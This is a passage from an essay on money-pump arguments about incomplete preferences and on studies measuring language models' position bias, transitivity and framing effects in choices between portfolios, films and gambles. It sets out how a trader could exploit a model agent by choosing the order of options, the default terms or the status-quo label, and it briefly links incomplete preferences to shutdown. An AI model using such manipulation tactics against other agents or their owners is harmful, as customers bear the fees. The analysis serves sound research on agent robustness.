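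On trammelling, Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it picked that direction arbitrarily and hasn't acquired a preference for hay. An agent that knows all its future offers likewise picks one of several acceptable plans at the start.

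If an agent receives offers it had never considered, its history can determine later choices that would otherwise have been open. Petersen proves limits on this effect for cases without chance events. Gaps in the agent's preferences can fill in only if new options appear, and the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how far this can go.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this merely moves all the trammelling to the start. This fairly describes a single run, since an agent that has chosen its plan behaves as though it had a ranking. Moving the trammelling to the start does not make the agent easier to exploit. It could matter more for shutdown, where the agent's first choice of plan might be the one people most want to influence.

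### Keeping what one already has

An even simpler policy, which requires no list of past options, is to accept a swap only if the agent prefers the new option to the one it has. The agent then refuses the orchestra place, so Chang's pump never starts. It also refuses all four of Gustafsson's offers, because it prefers none of them to A. But the policy doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, such as the recruit, who preferred each new contract to the old one and would still accept every swap.

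The policy can make the agent miss an improvement when it starts with a worse option. Suppose it holds A−, the law job at $100 less, and the dealer will exchange A− for B and then B for A, both for free. The agent does not rank A− against B, so it declines the first swap and keeps A−. It loses no money to the dealer, but it ends up $100 worse off than if it had made both swaps.

Wentworth once wrote that nothing was wrong with an agent that is never willing to trade in either direction. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue from these missed gains that gaps are unstable. They picture an agent with gaps as a committee. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. Both like sausage most and plain cheese least, but they rank the toppings in between differently.

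| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto.

Suppose Wentworth and Lorell are equally likely to hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they hold, so they end with mushroom or anchovy equally often, and the average utility is 1.5 for Wentworth and 2 for Lorell. Without the vetoes, they accept either trade and end with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, which raises the averages to 2 and 2.5. The committee then acts on a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

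The contract may need to be randomised. If the offer of pepperoni comes up twice as often as the offer of anchovy, Lorell gains nothing by giving up his veto completely. But if he gives it up with probability one half, they end up with anchovy as often as before and sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, so each gains a third of a unit on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that this process stops only when the agent maximises a utility function.

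Thornley accepts that the veto rule leads to dominated results but denies that an agent with gaps in its preferences has to use it. An agent that knows the dealer will let it trade A− for B and then B for A can accept B as a step towards A. Petersen's results support Thornley, since they cover missed gains as well as losses. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that it is odd for the members in their model to ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. They accept, too, that members who expect different offers might not find terms that suit both.

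Commenters also pointed out that contracts can be expensive to make and that chance completes the preferences only some of the time. In the example, Lorell keeps his veto in half of all cases, and in those cases the preferences remain incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the committee would then have reason to improve its contract again. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* accepts this step but wishes it were more constructive.

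The argument is strongest against an agent that can't see the next offer and keeps whatever it holds. A language model that receives each offer in a separate call could easily be such an agent, and a developer who trained it to keep its current option would give up some gains in return for protection against exploitation. The policy need not make the model refuse every trade. As one commenter observed, someone who can't rank an apple against a banana will still exchange the apple for a banana and $10,000.

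### Four ways of declining

When a language model has no ranking between two options, it might refuse to answer, say it has no preference, pick at random, or say it will keep what it has. A trader's next move depends on the response and on what happens when the model doesn't clearly accept or reject an offer.

The following table is an illustration. In the two middle columns, the model starts with A. The trader offers B for A and then A− for B, making each offer once, in a separate call. In the last column, the model starts with A−, the trader offers B and then A for free, and no swap happens without a clear answer.

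| What the model does | Ends with A− if no clear answer means no swap | Ends with A− if no clear answer means the swap goes ahead | Gets from A− to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Says it has no preference | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Keeps what it has | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model refuses to answer and nothing changes, the refusal has the same effect as keeping the current option. But the trader may write the terms so that a swap goes ahead unless the model objects, much as a free trial becomes a paid subscription unless the customer cancels. The model would object to swapping A for A−, because it prefers A. It doesn't object to swapping A for B or B for A−, so both swaps go ahead and the trader gains $100 every time. If each swap required the model's agreement, the model could avoid this loss by declining.

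A model that refuses every question does even worse under such terms, since the trader can exchange A for A− in a single step. Under terms that favour the model, refusing everything is safe but gets nothing done. A critic of Thornley similarly observed that nobody can exploit a rock, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that has gaps in its preferences and avoids dominated results. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor example of incomplete preferences, because it could equally well be indifferent between all options.

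The software around the model can also change the effect of a refusal. If a shopping program repeats the question until it receives an "A" or a "B", the model is forced to choose, and the third row of the table may apply.

If a model answers that it has no preference between two options, the trader learns which pairs to use and may also take the answer as permission to choose for the model. In the discussion of Thornley's argument, one commenter proposed swapping any two incomparable goods in whichever direction helped complete the pump, on the assumption that the agent wouldn't object. The trader chooses B over A, then A− over B, which leaves the model with A−, a worse option than A, after it twice said it had no preference.

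A program that records the answer as a tie exposes the model to the same exploitation if it breaks ties in the trader's favour. The record is also inaccurate, because a preferential gap is not a tie. A safer answer would be that either option is acceptable as long as the model doesn't end up with anything worse than A. This answer states Thornley's policy, but it works only if the condition is still in the model's context when the next offer arrives.

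If the model picks at random, the trader gains in a quarter of runs when he makes each offer once, and almost certainly succeeds if he can keep asking. He doesn't control the default, so changing it makes no difference to him. Picking at random is also the only response in the table that ever leads from A− to A for free, though only in a quarter of runs. The model could pick at random and still avoid the loss by making one draw at the start and keeping to it, or by excluding any option worse than one it has already given up.

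**Keeping the present option** is the only response that protects A under both defaults, because it counts as a clear answer. But someone else may decide what the model starts with. A trader who wants to get rid of A− can assign it to the model in the first prompt, and the model will then decline to exchange it for B. An experimenter can detect this policy by changing only which option the prompt describes as current. If the model keeps law when it starts with law and music when it starts with music, its answers depend on the starting point and don't show a ranking of the two careers.

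A model that has read the terms could also adapt its reply to them. If silence means the swap goes ahead, the model should say explicitly that it is keeping what it has.

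## How order, wording and role change the choice

A trader who writes an offer also decides which contract to mention first. The order shouldn't matter to an agent with one set of preferences over the contracts, and the money-pump argument assumes that it doesn't. If the order changes a language model's choice, there is no single answer to which contract the model prefers, and a trader can profit by choosing the order, without finding a cycle in the model's preferences.

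### A fee for coming first

Suppose a model rates two contracts as equally good but picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. In 20 separate calls, a trader offers to swap the contract the model holds for the other one. He always names the new contract first, and his fee for each swap is too small to change the percentage. The model accepts 14 offers on average, so it pays 14 fees to move back and forth between contracts it rates equally.

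| Contract named first | Average fees in 20 offers, sampling | Average fees in 20 offers, greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| The new one | 14 | 20 |
| The one the model holds | 6 | 0 |
| Chosen by coin toss each time | 10 | 10 |

An experimenter who asks about both orders and averages the answers gets 50%, which can be mistaken for harmless indifference. An agent that is indifferent between the contracts and would rather keep its money refuses all 20 offers. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to estimate how a model values the contracts, but not what a trader can collect, because the trader chooses the order.

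This pump needs only two contracts, so a test for cycles among three can't detect it. The experimenter has to compare the first two rows of the table instead. A program that tosses a coin for every answer also loses money, but it pays about 10 fees whichever contract comes first.

### Identical portfolios and nearly equal ones

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured this bias directly in June 2026. The researchers asked 12 models, none of which reasoned before answering, to choose between investment portfolios. Each prompt gave a portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and asked for a one-letter answer.

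In one test, both letters stood for the same portfolio. The second column of the table shows the average probability of the more popular letter, converted from the study's index. An unbiased model would score 50%, or about 59% if the researchers had to estimate its probabilities from 20 calls. The other columns cover transitivity and the effect of adding a third portfolio.

| Model | More popular letter, identical portfolios | Transitive sets of three | Independence from a worse third option (1 is perfect) |
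|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.4% | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 98.6% | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 100% | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 99.4% | 0.824 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 85.7% | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99% | 95.7% | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o | Over 99% | 100% | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | Over 99% | 100% | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Over 99% | 98.3% | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Over 99% | 96.8% | 0.122 |
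| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Over 99% | 100% | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Over 99% | 98.7% | 0.802 |

The researchers write in their main text that this bias has no economic consequence, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. Their appendix gives a reason to doubt that. They counted how often the seven open models picked the same position in both orders, which means position alone decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons where one portfolio offered more return for more risk, and in 42% where the two were about equally good. For Llama 3.1 70B, it happened in 59% of comparisons between about equally good portfolios.

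A trader therefore probably couldn't get one of these models to swap its portfolio directly for the same one with a much lower return. He would first have to swap it for a different portfolio of about the same value, as Chang's dealer goes from the law job to the orchestra place and back to a worse law job. Whenever position alone decides between two portfolios, a model that uses greedy selection will accept the swap in both directions, as long as the trader puts the new portfolio in the favoured position and charges little enough.

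The study's estimates also suggest how much a trader could charge. Putting a portfolio first shifted Llama 3.1 70B's choices about as much as raising its expected return from 6% to 10% would, based on a calculation from the fitted values. This figure is an average, and the bias varied between pairs. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on the study's main set of portfolios but the second on randomly drawn ones, so the trader would have to find out which position works for each pair.

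### What the transitivity scores leave out

Most transitivity scores are close to 100%, while a model that answered at random would score about 50%. The paper reports a lowest score of 95.7%, but its table lists 85.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These scores average out the effect of position. They are good evidence that the models weigh risk and return fairly consistently, but a model with a perfect score in the table can still accept a swap in both directions when the trader chooses the order of the options.

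All 12 models also passed the test of continuity. The researchers took a portfolio that a model preferred less than a middle portfolio and changed it in steps into one that the model preferred more. A model passed if its probability of choosing the changed portfolio over the middle one was at or below 50% at one step and at or above 50% at another. The test is easy to pass because the probability could rise and fall several times between the first step and the last.

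### Adding an option nobody should want

The last column of the table concerns a third portfolio, C, that is worse than both A and B. An agent that chooses by fixed utilities plus the noise of the softmax formula should pick C occasionally, but the odds of A against B should stay the same. The index is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|)),

where D is the change in the logarithm of those odds. A score of 1 means the odds didn't change, and a score of 0.5 means that they tripled or fell to a third. Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15. If A and B had been level before, C would have pushed one of them to 94% of the choices between the two.

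A score can be low even when the model's choices barely change. If the odds of A against B fall from 3,000:1 to 200:1, the score is also about 0.12, but the model still picks A almost every time. The scores for the proprietary models are also partly due to sampling noise, because the researchers estimated most of those odds from 50 calls or fewer. They conclude that a model's preferences stay in a fairly stable order but vary in strength, which would affect its choices only when two options are close.

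A trader looks for close options. He could add a bad third contract to an offer if he knew it made the model more likely to take the contract he wanted to sell. The index doesn't show which option the model becomes more likely to choose when the third is added, so he would have to test that first.

Recommendation programs choose from much larger menus. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Upadhyay asked four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 mini) to recommend films.

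| Condition | What it requires | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | No cycles between pairs of films | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Other films on the list don't change the order of two films | 30–59% |
| Sen's alpha | A film chosen from a long list is also chosen from a shorter list that includes it | 37–65% |
| Sen's beta | If two films tie on a short list, a longer list doesn't separate them | 4–6% |

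Upadhyay concludes that the models are much less consistent when they choose from sets than when they compare pairs. However, the violation rates for different conditions aren't directly comparable, because noise affects them differently. Suppose a recommender has a fixed ranking and names the best film on any list 80% of the time. If its favourite is on both lists, it will violate Sen's alpha at least 32% of the time. A model that follows its ranking on 80% of pairs produces cycles in only 16% of triples. Noise could therefore explain part of the difference, although the highest violation rates for alpha are about twice the 32% in this example.

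The result still limits what pairwise tests can show. A model that ranks films almost without cycles in pairs may choose a different film when the same candidates appear in a longer list. Shops usually offer more than two products, so pairwise tests may not predict what a model would choose there.

### The same portfolios in other words

The portfolio researchers also repeated their tests on the open models with two other prompts. One replaced the sentences with a compact list, and the other used neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". Transitivity scores changed by up to 10 percentage points. Gemma 2's score fell from 98.6% to 89.0% with the synonyms.

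The prompts had a larger effect on how much risk some models accepted. The researchers summarised each model's attitude to risk in a utility function,

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Ministral 3's β was 0.0114 with the original prompt and 0.0043 with either of the others.

Suppose a safe portfolio has an expected return of 3% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 18% and 45%. The fitted formula, with the effect of position removed, implies that Ministral picks the safe portfolio 74% of the time when the original prompt describes the two, and the risky one 65% of the time when the compact list does. A trader who used the original prompt to sell the safe portfolio and the compact list to sell the risky one would collect two fees in about three offers. With only one of the prompts, he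 would need more than four.

A prompt can also label one option as the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) found that every model it tested tended to favour the allocation of money labelled this way. This bias protects a model when the prompt describes its holdings accurately, because keeping the current option defeats most money pumps that exploit incomplete preferences. But a trader who writes the prompt can label his own contract the status quo and turn the bias to his advantage.

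### Models that reason first

None of the 12 models in the portfolio study reasoned before choosing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared models that reason first with models that don't. They tested 20 models, including partly trained versions of some, and asked 360 people in the United States to choose between the same gambles.

The researchers used three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a choice between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000. Each pair also had a version with losses in place of gains, and the researchers presented the gambles in both orders, with three kinds of request for an explanation. In some prompts they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions ten times each.

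The score for the effect of order was 1 minus the average difference, across all questions, between how often a model chose an option in one order and how often it chose it in the other. A model that picks the first of two equal contracts 70% of the time would score 0.6, because it chooses each contract 70% of the time when it is listed first and 30% when it is listed second.

The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly the same choices in either order. Order strongly affected the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had the lowest transitivity score in the portfolio study.

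The human answers were closer to those of the reasoning models in this respect. But Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as a single population, so one person's preference for the first gamble could cancel out another's preference for the second. The result therefore doesn't show that individual people were consistent.

They found a similar division for gains and losses, but this is weaker evidence of inconsistency. Under their measure, a chooser who prefers a sure gain of $3,500 to the gamble should prefer the gamble when both are losses. But a cautious person might take the sure gain and also accept the sure loss, to avoid an 80% chance of losing $5,000. One utility function can produce both choices. Winning $3,500 is a different outcome from losing it, whereas moving a gamble from the first line to the second doesn't change the gamble.

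Training a model for mathematical reasoning seems to do more to stabilize its choices than asking it to explain them. Ge and colleagues compared open models of the same family and size, such as Qwen 2.5 7B and its mathematical version, and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning consistently fell in the more stable group. In the portfolio study, the researchers told four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The bias towards the first position grew in three of them, and in the fourth it switched to the second position and became stronger. A model not trained for mathematical reasoning may write a justification for the option it was already likely to pick.

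Further training can also reduce the bias. The portfolio researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk and penalised it for treating identical portfolios differently. The share of choices going to the more popular letter then fell from 58% to less than 51%. They checked this only on portfolios, and the independence score of one of the two trained versions fell from 0.920 to 0.800.

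On this evidence, a trader who relies on the order of the options would do well against a fast conversational model but badly against a good reasoning model. Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles, and in most of them one option was worth noticeably more on average, which a reasoning model can work out by arithmetic. Neither study shows how a reasoning model chooses between two options that it calculates to be equal in value, and neither tested the leading models of autumn 2026.

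### One model in several roles

Developers often give a model a role by adding a sentence to its instructions. The 2025 paper *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, for instance, used the template "You are a character who is", followed by a description such as "an economist" or "a nurse", and changed nothing else about the model between roles.

Models that aren't given a role tend to do well on the budget tests that Andrews recommends. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), the GPT-3.5 experiment he cites, between 81 and 95 of every 100 simulated shoppers made no inconsistent purchases, depending on the kind of decision. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average efficiency scores between 0.953 and 1 for GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. Averages in comparable experiments on people ranged from 0.860 to 0.980.

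*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) compared GPT with versions of it in specialist roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, on budget and risk tasks. According to Andrews, the roles substantially reduced consistency.

Andrews advises testers to fix one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in separate roles should agree. Researchers sometimes want them to differ. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) assigned a model the roles of a householder and a chief executive because the researchers expected the first to pay more attention to personal income and the second to national output. But a model in the role of an economist is inconsistent even by Andrews's rule if its purchases contradict each other within a single batch.

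Disagreement between roles can still cost money. Suppose a company uses one model as both its purchasing and finance officer. The purchasing officer prefers a fast supplier and pays $20 to switch to it. The finance officer prefers a cheap supplier and pays $20 to switch back. The company now has its original supplier again and has lost $40.

The company would have lost the same amount by employing two people with these opinions, and nobody would call either of them irrational. If each role counts as a separate agent, as each conversation does for Goldstein, the company is at fault for giving both roles authority over the same contract. But if the company had told the model to serve the same goal in both roles, the disagreement would be a mistake in at least one of them.

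### Whether a contract listed first is another contract

A defender of the model could similarly say that "contract A, listed first" (A1) and "contract A, listed second" (A2) are two different options, just as staying at home is a different option for Broome's traveller when the alternative is mountaineering. With contract B labelled the same way, the model prefers A1 to B2 and B1 to A2. These preferences don't conflict, because they concern four different options.

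The defence that an option becomes a different option when its position in the prompt changes would make it impossible to observe a violation of transitivity among three options. To violate transitivity, an agent has to compare the three with one another. But if each prompt has two positions, any three options defined partly by position include two that share a position, and no prompt can offer both. All three choices could therefore never be observed, so no pattern of answers would count as a cycle among them.

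Broome answered that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The traveller's dislike of cowardice justifies such a preference, but it is hard to see how anyone could have a reason to prefer a contract because it appeared on the first line of an offer. By this rule A1 and A2 are the same option, so the model's choices between A and B are inconsistent.

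A drawback of the rule is that someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable before testing whether they are consistent. Followers of David Hume, who held that reason can't tell people what to want, may reply that the agent's own preferences should settle the matter. If the agent cares whether a contract came first, then A1 and A2 are different for that agent, however strange this seems to others.

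An experimenter could test the Humean reply by telling the model that it will receive contract A in any case and offering to list that contract first for $1. If the model declines whichever answer is listed first in the question, it shows no sign of a preference about position, so A1 and A2 are one option for it even by the Humean standard. If its choice depends on which answer is listed first, the test fails for the same reason as the original comparison.

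A model may also favour the first contract because it treats position as evidence of quality, since shops and search engines often put the best match at the top. In that case, it has one preference relation and a mistaken belief about the trader. The experimenter can check this by stating in the prompt that a coin toss decided the order. If the model still favours the first contract, this explanation is a poor one.

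Whether the same contract counts as a different option when it is listed on another line also depends on who bears the loss. Even if the model does care about position, a customer who owns the contracts gets the same contract whichever line it is on, and has to pay the fees.
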